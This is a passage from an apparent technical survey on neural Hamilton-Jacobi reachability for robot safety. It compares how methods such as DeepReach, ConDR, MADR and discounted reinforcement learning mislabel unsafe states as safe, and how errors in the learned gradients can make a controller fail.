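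The clearest comparison of ExactBC with a grid solution uses the rimless wheel, a hub with spokes and no tyre that rolls down a slope. Engineers use it as a simple model of walking. The wheel has no control input, and its angular velocity drops abruptly each time a new spoke hits the ground. The task is to find the states from which it settles into a steady rolling gait within 6.3 seconds. ExactBC recovered 98.1% of the true set, and the original DeepReach recovered 88.8%. A third version learned the difference between V and l without forcing it to be zero at τ = 0, and recovered only 83.92%. So the improvement comes from enforcing the condition exactly, and learning the difference alone is not enough. The two weaker networks missed states mainly near the angle at which the wheel changes spokes.

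The rimless wheel is a goal-reaching problem, so a value of zero or below means success. A missed state is one from which the wheel would reach the gait although the learned value is positive. The learned value is too high, as in a false-safe state, but here the error is harmless because the user only rules out a good starting state. The dangerous error would be a learned value that is too low, and the recovery figures do not include those errors. The figures show that a soft terminal condition distorts the value, but they do not measure how often it would cause a state that leads to a collision to be labeled safe.

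Evidence from avoidance problems is weaker. On the bicycle robot described earlier, ExactBC's lead over DeepReach was under three percentage points on a coarse grid. An exact terminal condition also doesn't stop the value from being too high at longer horizons, as happened with the drone. N_θ can be positive, and then V_θ exceeds l, which the true value never does. Givens and colleagues found that V_θ exceeded l by up to 0.018 on Air3D and 0.028 on Air6D for DeepReach in its ExactBC form.

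### ConDR: training towards a lower value

Givens and colleagues designed ConDR (Conservative DeepReach) to meet the conditions of the bound as closely as a network can. It changes both the form of the learned value and the loss.

The learned value becomes

V_θ = l − τ · softplus(N_θ), where softplus(z) = ln(1 + eᶻ)

Softplus is always positive, so whatever the weights are, V_θ is below l at every state when τ > 0 and equals l when τ = 0. V_θ therefore satisfies both the terminal condition and the inequality in the obstacle branch.

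No such construction exists for the differential branch, so it has to be handled through the loss. The first term of the loss is the average of max(r + ε, 0), where ε is a small safety margin. This term is zero when r ≤ −ε and grows in proportion to any excess. The network will miss this target by some amount, but r is still negative if the miss is smaller than ε. Givens and colleagues set ε to 0.085 for the quadrotor and 0.02 for all other systems.

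Training with this term alone produced the network mentioned earlier that labelled every state unsafe. A second term, the average of the smaller of |r + ε| and l − V_θ, prevents this. It is low only if r is close to −ε or the value is close to the margin, and the exact solution has the same property. A third term lightly penalizes r below −ε to help the optimization.

The ablation on Air3D shows how much each part contributes. A violation is again a sampled point where r or V_θ − l is above zero:

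| Training variant | States with V_θ ≤ V | Points with a violation | Overlap of unsafe sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepReach | 66% | 25% | 0.939 |
| DeepReach with V_θ held below l | 91% | 23% | 0.963 |
| The same, with only the first loss term and ε = 0 | 100% | 0% | 0.086 |
| All three loss terms, ε = 0 | 94% | 26% | 0.962 |
| ConDR (all three loss terms, ε = 0.02) | 96% | 1.2% | 0.929 |
| ConDR without holding V_θ below l | 73% | 17% | 0.924 |
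| ConDR without the second loss term | 98% | 0.6% | 0.707 |

Holding the value below l did the most to remove optimism and also improved the overlap. The safety margin was the most effective term against violations, which were as common as in DeepReach when all three terms were used but ε = 0. The weights of the loss terms help explain this. Away from the margin, an r that is too high by some amount adds 2.2 times that amount to the loss, and an r that is too low adds 1.35 times. The loss is therefore only mildly one-sided, and most of the protection comes from aiming r below zero. This also enlarges the learned unsafe set, which lowers the overlap from 0.962 to 0.929.

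Across all four systems, ConDR had violations at 1% to 3% of sampled points, compared with 25% to 52% for DeepReach and MADR. A combination of ConDR and MADR had violations at 7% to 11%, because the labels pull the value away from the target that ConDR's loss sets.

ConDR cut violations on the quadrotor from 49% of points to 3%, but the largest ones shrank far less. Givens and colleagues sampled 200,000 points for each system and estimated, with 99.9% confidence, a level that the violation stays below on 99% of the box. On the quadrotor, this level was 0.158 for ConDR, about two thirds of DeepReach's 0.231. On Air3D, it was 0.004 for ConDR and 0.018 for DeepReach.

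Only some of ConDR's guarantees apply to a trained network. V_θ < l holds for any weights. The strongest theorem concerns the exact solution of the shifted equation that ConDR trains towards, V_ε:

V − ετ ≤ V_ε ≤ V

The upper bound, V_ε ≤ V, follows from the comparison principle because V_ε has r ≤ −ε < 0. The lower bound, V_ε ≥ V − ετ, holds because V − ετ meets the conditions of the shifted equation and V_ε is the largest function that does. With ε = 0.02 and a one-second horizon, the exact solution V_ε would have no false-safe states and would be at most 0.02 too low. A trained network only approximates this solution, and ConDR's false-safe rate on Air3D was lower than DeepReach's but not zero.

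For a trained network, the bound with δ suggests counting a state as safe only if V_θ > δτ. This rule is a certificate only if r ≤ δ at every point, and the estimate from samples leaves out 1% of the box. Another theorem, on errors in the model of the machine, has the same limitation, because it guarantees that an error of up to ε in the Hamiltonian is harmless if r ≤ −ε everywhere.

### Discounting in reinforcement learning

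Reinforcement learning trains a value from transitions, each consisting of a state, an input and the state that follows, so it can work with a simulator when nobody has written down the equations of motion. Leaving out the disturbance, the natural update is

V(x) = min { l(x), max over u of V(x′) }

where x′ is the next state. Over an infinite horizon, this equation has more than one solution, again including any constant below every margin. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the underlying reason, which is that the update is not a contraction: it does not bring any two value functions closer together by a fixed factor, so repeating it need not lead to one answer.

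However, none of the false solutions exceeds the true value V. For any solution W, if the controller always chooses the input with the highest next W, then W never falls along the trajectory. W also never exceeds the margin, so W ≤ V, just as in the comparison principle. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024) proved a related result in *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*, for a version that records only "safe" or "unsafe". Every solution, except the one that labels everything unsafe, labels as safe a set of states where the controller can remain forever without failure.

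Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, made the update a contraction by adding a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. With V′ for the best next value, it becomes

V = (1 − γ) l + γ min(l, V′)

The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that discounting gives the equation a single solution, and that standard learning methods converge to it. Researchers often interpret the discount factor γ as the probability that the episode continues. With probability 1 − γ, the episode ends immediately and only the current margin counts.

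An episode that ends before the crash counts as safe, and so the discounted value is too high even when a computer solves the equation exactly. The term (1 − γ) l replaces (1 − γ) min(l, V′), which is never larger. Consider a path on which the machine has no choice. The margin is 1 at every state until the last, which is a failure state with a value of −0.1. The true value is −0.1 all along the path. One step before the end, the discounted value is (1 − γ) − 0.1γ, and k steps before the end it is

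1 − 1.1γᵏ

With γ = 0.9, a state one step from certain failure gets a value of 0.01 and counts as safe, and a state ten steps away gets 0.62. With γ = 0.99, only states ten or more steps from the failure are mislabeled as safe, and with γ = 0.999, only states 96 or more steps from it are.

Discounting has the same effect on the braking car. With γ = 0.99 and steps of 0.02 seconds, the exact discounted value at v = −2 is about p − 1.47 instead of p − 2. A car at that speed between 1.47 and 2 units from the wall therefore has a positive value even though it cannot stop in time. With γ = 0.999, the learned stopping distance would be 1.93. The step length matters as much as γ, since halving the step at a fixed γ doubles the discount per second.

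The optimism caused by discounting is specific to problems of pure avoidance. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses the same interpretation of γ for problems where the machine must also reach a goal, but there an episode that ends early succeeds only if the machine is already at the goal. The discounted value is therefore pessimistic, because ending early can only make success harder.

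The usual remedy is to raise γ towards 1 during training, because the discounted solution then approaches the true value. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) object in *λ-Reachability* that this trades stability for accuracy, since the contraction weakens as γ approaches 1. Any run also stops at some γ below 1, and the path above shows that the computed value then still doesn't reflect a failure far enough ahead. Castellano and colleagues add that engineers compensate for the lost accuracy with conservative thresholds, but that the resulting set may not be one in which the machine can stay safe.

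*Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the smallest margin with a cost that accumulates along the trajectory, so that the value is negative exactly when the machine can end up inside the failure set. If the cost is never positive, discounting shrinks the total but cannot change its sign. However, the values for distant failures would be very close to zero, and a network's ordinary error could easily be larger than they are.

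### Errors that travel backwards in time

Discounting is a flaw in the equation, and training adds another source of error through bootstrapping, in which the target for each state is largely the network's own estimate at the next state. If that estimate is too high, the error spreads to the state before it and then to earlier ones. The effect of a failure also moves back only one step per update.

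Chen and colleagues measured this effect on a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid robot. They trained networks to predict whether the robot would fall or be hit under a fixed control policy. A state is "doomed" here if that policy leads to a fall or a hit, even if a better policy could avoid it. With one-step targets and γ raised from 0.9 to 0.99, the networks labelled 49% of doomed states safe on flat ground, and about 60% on rough terrain and among moving obstacles.

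Their own method takes the worst margin observed over a random number of steps, 100 on average, before using the network's estimate. A failure within those steps directly affects the earlier state's value. The share of doomed states labelled safe fell to 0.2% on flat ground and to between 6% and 6.5% on the other two tasks. With an average of two steps, it was still 32% to 48%.

They also ran their method with a single step, which they describe as the one-step update with γ = 1. It did about as badly as the discounted baseline, at 47% to 60%, which they take as evidence against one-step targets themselves. But at each step, the method has a 1% chance of ignoring the network's estimate. On average, its one-step target is 0.01 l + 0.99 min(l, V′), which is the discounted update with γ = 0.99. The run therefore does not show how much of the optimism came from the one-step targets and how much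 from the discount.

On the real robot, the longer targets helped less. On flat ground, the method labelled 20% of doomed states safe, compared with 45% for the discounted baseline. With balls thrown at the robot, the rates were 31% and 72%. Chen and colleagues suspect that noisy sensors make long predictions less reliable.

DeepReach has no discount and no one-step targets, but errors still build up in it. The error δτ that the bound permits grows with the horizon. Extending the horizon gradually during training limits the build-up. When Feng and colleagues trained on all times at once, even with labels from model predictive control, the volume they could verify as safe fell from 94% to zero on the quadrotor and from 76% to zero on the race car, but hardly changed on the simple drone.

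*Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* cuts the horizon into windows and trains a separate network for each, starting with the window nearest the end. Once a network is trained, its weights stay fixed, and its values serve as the terminal condition for the window before it. If those values are too high by η, then by the argument for soft terminal conditions, the earlier window starts with an error of η and adds its own. Before fixing a network, the method therefore compares it with rollouts through the window and gives extra weight to states that the network labels safe but that turn out unsafe in the rollout.

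The same paper tested a reinforcement learning baseline on a goal-reaching problem with 40 state variables and a known solution. The baseline updates its value, controller and adversary together, so all its targets shift at once. It predicted success for 23% of the states from which success is impossible, compared with 2.3% for the windowed method. But it predicted success for only 24% of the states from which success is possible. Its labels were almost unrelated to the truth, so training failed in general rather than producing a bias towards optimism.

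## Sign errors near the boundary of the unsafe set

A learned value function can be wrong at almost every state and still label nearly all of them correctly. Suppose the learned value at a state is V_θ = V + e, where V is the true value and e is a positive error. The state is false-safe only if V is above −e and no higher than 0. Deeper inside the unsafe set, the same error leaves the learned value negative, so the label is still correct. Small errors therefore cause false-safe labels only in a thin layer just inside the zero level set.

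### How far an error moves the boundary

For the braking car at v = −1, the true value is p − 0.5. Suppose the learned value is 0.05 too high everywhere. At p = 0.47 the true value is −0.03 and the learned value is 0.02, so the network labels the state safe. Even under full braking, the car needs another 0.03 units to stop, so it hits the wall at a speed of about 0.24. The learned boundary is at p = 0.45, so every position between 0.45 and 0.5 is false-safe.

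In general, an error e moves the boundary by about e / |∇V|, measured at right angles to it, where |∇V| is the length of the gradient. The same error therefore moves the boundary further where V is nearly flat. For the car at v = −1, the gradient has length √2, so the boundary shifts by 0.035 at right angles and by 0.05 along the position axis.

The choice of margin function alone can make V flat at the boundary. Replacing l = p with l = p³ for the braking car leaves the failure set and the unsafe set unchanged, but the value for an approaching car becomes (p − v²/2)³, which has zero slope at the boundary. An error of 0.05 can now mislabel as safe every unsafe state with p − v²/2 above −0.37. At v = −1 the learned boundary moves from 0.5 to 0.13, about seven times as far as before. A signed distance avoids this at τ = 0, because its slope is 1. V can still flatten at longer horizons if the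 system's motion brings different starting states onto nearly the same path.

Flatness also makes an error bound less useful. *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) derives a formal bound ε on the error of the learned value. All unsafe states then have V_θ ≤ ε, and all states with V_θ ≤ −ε are unsafe, so only states with values between −ε and ε are undecided. If ε = 0.05 and the network happens to be exact, the undecided band for the car is 0.1 units of position wide with l = p and 0.74 units wide with l = p³.

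In the Air3D results of Givens and colleagues, DeepReach's learned unsafe set works out at 9.15% of the box, and it grows to 11.6% when they raise the threshold from zero to 0.036. A uniform error of 0.01 would therefore move about 0.7% of the box across the boundary, which is about 8% of the true unsafe set. Bansal and Tomlin's typical errors on this game were slightly larger than 0.01. If those errors had all been positive, several percent of the unsafe states would have been false-safe. DeepReach's false-safe rate was only 0.22%, and its learned unsafe set is 6% larger than the true one, which suggests that its errors near this boundary are mostly negative.

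### Corners where two escapes are equally good

Some parts of the boundary may be more prone to positive errors than others. Imagine a vehicle that moves steadily towards a pole of radius 1 and can slide left or right at up to 1 unit per second. It draws level with the pole in τ seconds, its sideways offset from the pole's centre is s, and only the offset at that moment counts. Sliding right gives a final margin of s + τ − 1, and sliding left gives −s + τ − 1. The controller takes the better of the two:

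V = max(s, −s) + τ − 1 = |s| + τ − 1

At s = 0 the two escapes are equally good, and V has a corner.

A smooth function can only round off the corner of |s| at s = 0. A common approximation, √(s² + w²), is too high by w at the corner and by less further out. With w = 0.1 and τ = 0.95, the true value at s = 0 is −0.05 and the rounded value is 0.05, so a vehicle certain to hit the pole gets a "safe" label. Averaging |s| over a small window also makes the value at the corner too high, because |s| rises on both sides.

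Smooth fits in general tend to behave this way, but not always. The least-squares parabola for |s| between −1 and 1 is 0.19 too high at the corner, s = 0, but 0.08 too low at s = ±0.5. The smooth function s · tanh(s/w) never exceeds |s|.

Dubins3D has the same kind of corner. A car that starts 0.55 m from the disc's centre and heads straight for it has a value of about −0.02, since even the hardest turn clips the disc by 2 cm. V rises by about 0.39 m per radian as the heading turns away from the centre in either direction. If a network rounds the corner with w = 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees), its value for the head-on car is 0.04 too high, and the state becomes false-safe. The learned boundary for head-on approaches is about 5 cm too close to the disc.

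Rounding a corner formed by a minimum tends to have the opposite effect. Such a corner occurs where two obstacles are equally threatening, or where the disturbance has two equally good attacks. Near the corner, V looks like −|s|, and a rounded version lies below it, so the error is on the cautious side.

With two escapes, a state is unsafe only if both fail, so the unsafe set is the intersection of two regions and has a corner that points outward. An approximation that rounds this corner cuts off the tip and labels the unsafe states in it safe. With two threats, a state is unsafe if either succeeds, so the unsafe set is the union of two regions and has a notch. Rounding fills in the notch and labels the safe states in it unsafe. In Air3D, the two curves of the boundary meet at a tip.

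### What trained networks do at corners

Jimenez, Tejerina-Pérez and colleagues (2026), in *Low Residuals, Wrong Value*, trained 120 networks on a chase with a known solution. The pursuer moves at speed 1.2 and the evader at speed 1, in a space of one, two or four dimensions whose opposite edges join up. The value is the time to capture, capped at the remaining time τ:

V = min(τ, (d − 0.08) / 0.2)

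where d is the distance between the players and 0.08 is the capture distance. All the kinks in the interior come from minima.

The most accurate design, which receives d as an input, came within 5% of the true value at every tested state in all 30 runs. Its only notable error was a narrow peak of up to about 0.1 at the kink where the two terms of the minimum are equal. This supports the part of the argument about where smooth networks err. Jimenez and colleagues report the error's size but not its sign, although the smoothed minimum they use to explain it lies below the true value. They also excluded a strip around the game's other interior kink, where two routes to the evader are equally short, from both training and testing.

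The game has one kink that bends upward like |s|, at the edge of the capture region, where V rises from zero with a slope of 5. In four dimensions, a network that had to learn the distance rounded this kink, and its value rose from zero with a slope of about 3. Because training held the value at zero on one side, the rounding made it too low on the other, contrary to the simple argument, and the error spread outward. These experiments did not test the riskiest case, a corner between two escapes in the interior, so the claim that networks are too optimistic there remains plausible but unmeasured.

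The same study found a larger problem: networks can learn kinks that the true value does not have. A function can satisfy the equation everywhere except at a few kinks and still be far from V. Random samples almost never land exactly on a kink, so these errors barely affect the residual. *Viscosity-Informed Generative Actor-Critic for High-Dimensional Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) points out that the network is differentiable but the true solution need not be, so a small residual is not a stable measure of the error when V has kinks. A network built on periodic waves ended with false kinks in all 30 of its runs. The median share of states within 5% of the true value was 44% in one dimension and 16% in four.

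Those false solutions were too low. For an equation of that form, a theorem guarantees that they never exceed the true value. If a controller acts alone, however, the equation is the mirror image, and false solutions are never below V. The vehicle sliding past the pole has one that is easy to write down:

W = max(|s| + τ, 2(τ − |s|)) − 1

W equals V at τ = 0, and away from its creases it satisfies ∂W/∂τ = |∂W/∂s| exactly. At s = 0 and τ = 0.8, the true value is −0.2, but W is 0.6. A network that learned W would have a residual near zero at almost every sample, yet it would label this unsafe state safe by a wide margin. When the controller and the disturbance both affect the outcome, as in Air3D, false solutions can overestimate or underestimate the true value.

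Jimenez and colleagues detected false creases without knowing V, by comparing the value at a point with the values a short step away on either side. The test cleanly separated the runs with false creases from the correct ones, but they chose its threshold after seeing the results, and the test does not apply to games like Air3D. They did not test DeepReach, but they mention its gradual extension of the horizon as a possible remedy.

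### Networks compared with the grid solution

The most detailed measurements of sign errors come from Givens and colleagues, who compared four networks with the grid solution at the full one-second horizon. ConDR-MADR combines ConDR's one-sided loss with MADR's labels from model predictive control. The figures are means and standard deviations over five training runs on Air3D and three on Air6D:

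| System | Network | Overlap of unsafe sets | False-safe rate (%) | False-unsafe rate (%) | States with V_θ ≤ V (%) | Largest V_θ − l |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air3D | DeepReach | 0.939 ± 0.008 | 0.22 ± 0.04 | 0.59 ± 0.08 | 65.9 ± 1.6 | 0.018 |
| Air3D | MADR | 0.952 ± 0.004 | 2.66 ± 0.35 | 0.21 ± 0.01 | 44.0 ± 4.3 | 0.027 |
| Air3D | ConDR | 0.929 ± 0.004 | 0.09 ± 0.18 | 0.71 ± 0.06 | 95.9 ± 0.5 | −0.005 |
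| Air3D | ConDR-MADR | 0.963 ± 0.002 | 1.72 ± 0.13 | 0.20 ± 0.02 | 74.0 ± 2.8 | −0.005 |
| Air6D | DeepReach | 0.950 ± 0.002 | 1.23 ± 0.24 | 0.32 ± 0.03 | 46.6 ± 9.6 | 0.028 |
| Air6D | MADR | 0.933 ± 0.006 | 1.96 ± 0.03 | 0.40 ± 0.05 | 52.9 ± 0.8 | 0.045 |
| Air6D | ConDR | 0.924 ± 0.004 | 0.06 ± 0.01 | 0.65 ± 0.04 | 99.4 ± 0.1 | −0.002 |
| Air6D | ConDR-MADR | 0.936 ± 0.003 | 0.23 ± 0.05 | 0.52 ± 0.03 | 93.0 ± 0.1 | −0.004 |

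On Air3D, MADR has a higher overlap than DeepReach, so choosing by overlap would favor it, but its false-safe rate is twelve times as high. Out of a million states, MADR mislabels about 4,200 and DeepReach about 5,600. Of these errors, 2,300 of MADR's are unsafe states labeled safe, compared with 190 of DeepReach's.

MADR's labels may be part of the reason. Feng and colleagues' labels for the drone erred on the low side, but MADR's labels also depend on an opponent's moves. For half of the labels, MADR takes these moves from the gradient of the network it is still training. If that gradient is wrong, the opponent makes poor moves, which make escape easier than it should be and can make the label too high. The other half of the labels reverse the roles and can be too low for the same reason.

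DeepReach's false-safe rate rises from 0.22% to 1.23% when the same game has six state variables instead of three. The two tests have different mixes of relative positions, but this is unlikely to explain a more than fivefold increase, because the rates for MADR and ConDR fell slightly between the same two systems. DeepReach's overlap improved from 0.939 to 0.950. Its learned unsafe set was 6% larger than the true one with three variables and 3% larger with six, so it had less excess volume to offset errors. Bansal and Tomlin's mean squared error, which ignores the sign of the error, hardly changed between the two versions.

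The values computed by DeepReach and MADR are at or below the true value V at only 44% to 66% of states, which is close to chance. Most of the overestimates are harmless because V is too far from zero for the error to change its sign. On Air6D, DeepReach overestimates V at 53% of states but mislabels only 0.09% of all states as safe.

ConDR has the lowest false-safe rate on both systems, but its Air3D rate is an average over five runs that differed widely. Four of the networks had no false-safe states, so the fifth must have had a rate of about 0.45%, twice DeepReach's average. The training method makes a low rate likely but does not guarantee it for a particular network.

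*MADR* (Teoh, Tonkens and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite ranking of MADR and DeepReach in its own tests. The game has the same form as Air6D, with a speed of 0.5 m/s, a capture radius of 0.36 m and a horizon of 3 seconds. The true unsafe set fills 7.51% of the tested volume. MADR's unsafe set fills 7.82% and plain DeepReach's fills 4.60%, so DeepReach labels at least about 39% of the unsafe states safe.

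The paper nevertheless gives DeepReach an overlap of 0.969. This is consistent with the overlap of the safe sets but too high for that of the unsafe sets, which is at most 4.60/7.51, or 0.61. If MADR's overlap of 0.997 is also for the safe sets, its false-safe rate is at most about 0.2%, a tenth of its rate on Air6D.

DeepReach's error is too large to be confined to a thin layer at the boundary. The vehicles are already within capture distance in between 4% and 4.5% of the tested volume. If DeepReach's network labelled those states correctly, it found few of the surrounding states from which capture is unavoidable.

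Several differences between the two comparisons could explain the reversal. Teoh and colleagues used a horizon three times as long, which gives errors more time to build up. They also trained for 150,000 iterations instead of 15,000 and used far more labels. Because a false-safe rate depends on the problem and on how the network was trained, it would be risky to apply either ranking to a new system.

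### Unsafe-set volume at equal false-safe rates

Any network can miss fewer unsafe states by labeling more states unsafe. This may explain ConDR's low false-safe rates, since ConDR also has the highest false-unsafe rate on both systems. An engineer could get a similar effect from DeepReach by raising the threshold for "safe" from zero to some positive number c.

Givens and colleagues tested this by adjusting c separately for each network until its false-safe rate was just under a chosen target. They then measured the volume that each network labels unsafe. If ConDR were only DeepReach with a lower value everywhere, the two volumes would be equal. The table gives them as percentages of the box:

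| Network | Air3D, below 5% | Air3D, below 3% | Air3D, below 1% | Air6D, below 5% | Air6D, below 3% | Air6D, below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepReach | 8.54 | 8.76 | 9.00 | 7.16 | 7.34 | 7.60 |
| MADR | 8.35 | 8.56 | 8.86 | 7.20 | 7.43 | 7.79 |
| ConDR | 8.27 | 8.50 | 8.82 | 7.16 | 7.36 | 7.63 |
| ConDR-MADR | 8.22 | 8.44 | 8.84 | 7.11 | 7.30 | 7.54 |

The true unsafe set fills 8.63% of the box on Air3D and 7.36% on Air6D.

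On Air3D, ConDR's boundary has a better shape than DeepReach's and is not just further out. At a false-safe rate of 1%, even a perfectly placed boundary would have to enclose 99% of the true unsafe set, or 8.54% of the box. DeepReach labels another 0.46% of the box unsafe, while ConDR labels only another 0.28%, an excess about 40% smaller. The gap between ConDR and plain MADR is only 0.04% of the box, about the size of the variation between training runs.

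ConDR's advantage disappears on Air6D, where its volume equals DeepReach's at the 5% target and is slightly larger at the other two. The differences are within the variation between runs, but they don't support the paper's general claim that ConDR's unsafe sets are smaller at matched rates. An engineer with a grid solution for setting the threshold could have got equally good labels from DeepReach. ConDR-MADR keeps a small advantage, with the lowest volume at all three targets.

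The comparison also doesn't cover the low false-safe rates that make ConDR attractive. As trained, ConDR has false-safe rates of 0.09% and 0.06%, but the strictest target in the comparison is 1%. Givens and colleagues had to lower ConDR's threshold to reach that target, which made it less conservative. The results don't show how much volume DeepReach would need to reach 0.1%, and the last few false-safe states may be much harder to remove than the first.

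### Finding false-safe states along the boundary

Givens and colleagues also plotted the errors at the relative headings and positions where DeepReach and MADR miss most. The wrong labels run along the boundary of the unsafe set, as expected when errors are small. The researchers did not count errors near the tip separately, so the plots do not show whether corners are worse.

DeepReach trains on states spread evenly over the box, and only a small share fall close to the boundary. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) criticises DeepReach for needing more data to place the boundary accurately as systems become more complex, and proposes sampling at the boundary instead. That should help with errors that arise at the boundary, but it may do less for errors that begin elsewhere and build up along a trajectory.

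Another approach is to search a trained network for its mistakes. *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) looks for two kinds of counterexample under a fixed controller: failure states labelled safe, and states labelled safe whose next state is labelled unsafe. Every trajectory that starts in a state labelled safe and ends in failure must contain one of these, so a network with no counterexamples has no wrong "safe" labels for that controller.

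Counterexamples lie near the boundary of the learned safe set, because one time step is too short to leave the set from deep inside. They are also sparse along the boundary. An ordinary gradient search heads almost straight for the boundary, takes ever smaller steps to avoid crossing it, and gets stuck at a point that may not be a counterexample. Yang and colleagues turn the search direction near the boundary so that the search continues along it. One of their test systems is the double integrator, which has the same dynamics as the braking car. Even in this two-dimensional problem, the network's safe set was larger than the true one before they corrected it. They attribute such errors to both discounting and the network's limited accuracy.

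In *Neural State Classification for Hybrid Systems* (2018), Phan, Paoletti and colleagues had already used a similar cycle of search and retraining on networks that output a yes-or-no label instead of a value. Their search also found false-safe states at the boundary between the two labels. On models of a neuron, a quadcopter and a helicopter, retraining on these states left no false-safe states in a test set of 10,000 within five to ten rounds, though the false-unsafe rate rose slightly. On a model of a car's powertrain with strongly nonlinear dynamics, 150 rounds reduced false-safe states only from 0.33% to 0.15% of all samples, and the search was still finding about 70 false-safe states in each round.

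## Gradient errors and the controller derived from them

A machine can crash from a state that the network correctly labels safe, because the label depends only on the sign of the learned value, while the induced controller uses its gradient. Two functions can be very close in value and still have quite different gradients. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) notes that, for learned safety functions in general, neither accurate values nor an accurate safe set guarantees accurate gradients. Software can differentiate the network exactly, but this gives the network's gradient, which can differ from that of V.

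### How the slopes set the command

In most vehicle models, the inputs enter the equations of motion linearly:

f(x, u, d) = f₀(x) + g₁(x)u₁ + … + gₘ(x)uₘ + terms in d

Here gⱼ(x) is the direction in which input j pushes the state. The rate of change of the learned value then contains uⱼ only in the product Cⱼuⱼ, where

Cⱼ = ∇V_θ · gⱼ(x)

is the gradient projection for that input. If every input has its own limits, the controller can maximise each product separately. It sets uⱼ to its upper limit if Cⱼ is positive and to its lower limit if Cⱼ is negative. A disturbance that enters in the same way takes the opposite limits. Engineers call this bang-bang control.

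As with the braking car, an error changes the command only if it flips the sign, which gives the opposite extreme, such as full throttle instead of full braking. Errors in directions the inputs cannot push the state also make no difference. *Bounding the Error of Value Functions in Sobolev Norm* (Jones and Peet, 2025) constructs a value function whose slope errors grow without limit while its controller becomes nearly optimal. The errors are all at right angles to the system's motion.

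Inputs that share a limit behave differently. If a thruster can point in any direction but has a fixed maximum thrust, the best thrust points along the vector of projections. An error that turns this vector by 20 degrees reduces the thrust's effect by only 6%.

When each input has its own limits, getting the sign of Cⱼ wrong makes V fall at a rate equal to the true |Cⱼ| times the width of that input's range. The sign flips only if the size of the error in Cⱼ exceeds the true |Cⱼ|. Small errors can therefore cause only flips that make V fall slowly, but these flips can last a long time.

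In Air3D, the evader's projection is the expression V₁x₂ − V₂x₁ − V₃, called the switching term. The evader should turn left if it is positive and right if it is negative. The term combines three slopes that can nearly cancel. At τ = 0 the value equals the margin, so V₁ = x₁/r, V₂ = x₂/r and V₃ = 0, where r is the distance between the vehicles. The switching term is then zero, because turning does not change the distance at that instant. For vehicles closing on each other with a short time-to-go, the term is about −0.75 τx₂/r to first order, so the evader should turn away from the side the pursuer is on.

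Suppose the pursuer is half a metre away, 30 degrees to the left, with 0.1 seconds remaining. V₁ and V₂ are about 0.87 and 0.5, but the switching term is only −0.04, so an error of 0.04 in V₃ is enough to make the evader turn the wrong way. After 0.1 seconds, the wrong turn leaves the evader about 1.1 cm closer to the pursuer than the correct turn would, which is a small difference compared with the collision radius of 25 cm.

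### A ripple that stops the car from braking

For the braking car, a small error can last all the way to the wall. The exact value for an approaching car is p − v²/2, and its slope in v is |v|. Suppose a network has learned

V_θ = p − v²/2 + 0.01 sin(200v)

This approximation is within 0.01 of the true value everywhere. Its mean squared error is 5 × 10⁻⁵, half the error Bansal and Tomlin reported for DeepReach against the Air3D grid, and it misplaces the boundary by at most 0.01 units of position.

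Its slope in v is |v| + 2cos(200v), or about 1 + 2cos(200v) near v = −1. There the slope varies between −1 and 3, and it is negative at a third of velocities, where the cosine is below −1/2. In these velocity bands, each about 0.01 wide, the induced controller applies maximum acceleration towards the wall.

A car that starts at v = −1 is outside the bands, so it brakes. At v ≈ −0.995 it reaches a crest of the ripple, where the slope changes from positive to negative. If the car slows down more, the controller accelerates it towards the wall, and if it speeds up, the controller brakes. The command flips between full braking and full acceleration towards the wall. The average acceleration is zero, so the velocity stays at the crest. Even from 100 units away, where the true value is 99.5, the car drives into the wall at almost its original speed.

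Starting further away does not help, because the position of the crest depends only on v. A safety filter with a higher threshold would hand over control earlier but fail in the same way. Updating the command less often does not help either. With a new command every 0.02 seconds, a car that starts at v = −1 ends up alternating between −0.98 and −0.96.

Crests appear at speeds below the ripple's height times its frequency, here 0.01 × 200 = 2. A car that starts faster than this brakes correctly until its speed is just below 2, and then sticks. With a ripple one tenth as high, the car would slow to just under 0.2 before sticking.

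Jones and Peet give a similar example in which the error covers only a small region. The controller has one second to bring a state from 1 as close to zero as it can, and the best it can reach is about 0.37. Their approximate value function equals the true one except for a narrow dip at 0.75. Low values are desirable in this problem, so the state gets stuck near the dip. This still happens as they make the dip narrower and shallower, even though the average errors in both value and slope go to zero.

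### What the equation detects

Training on the equation would penalise the braking car's ripple heavily. The learned value does not depend on τ, so its residual is r = −H. Near v = −1, the car's motion contributes −1 to H and the best input contributes the size of the slope in v, which gives

r = 1 − |1 + 2cos(200v)|

The exact value has residual r = 0, while the rippled value has residuals from −2 to 1. Since V_θ − l is about −0.5 here, DeepReach's loss would average about 0.43. By comparison, its violations on Air3D rarely exceeded 0.018.

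A loss that compares V_θ with correct labels would average only 0.006. The one-step update in reinforcement learning also compares values, so the ripple would cause a mismatch of at most about 0.02. Both errors are so small that training would do little to remove the ripple.

At the crest the slope in v is zero, so r has its highest value, 1. The car stays at the crest for the whole drive, and the learned value falls by 1 unit per second as the car approaches the wall. This fits the earlier bound V_θ ≤ V + δτ, whose proof follows a machine under the induced controller. If V_θ ≤ l and r ≤ δ everywhere, the same proof shows that this controller keeps the margin at or above V_θ − δτ under any disturbance.

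Jang and Xiao state the case δ = 0 for systems without a disturbance. If V_θ never exceeds the margin and r is never positive where V_θ ≥ 0, the induced controller keeps the system in the region where V_θ ≥ 0. ConDR's training is designed to meet this condition, but random samples can miss a narrow dip like the one at 0.75.

### A bound on the controller's loss

Jones and Peet's main theorem bounds how much worse the induced controller performs than the best one:

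loss ≤ C × (largest error in the value + largest errors in its slopes)

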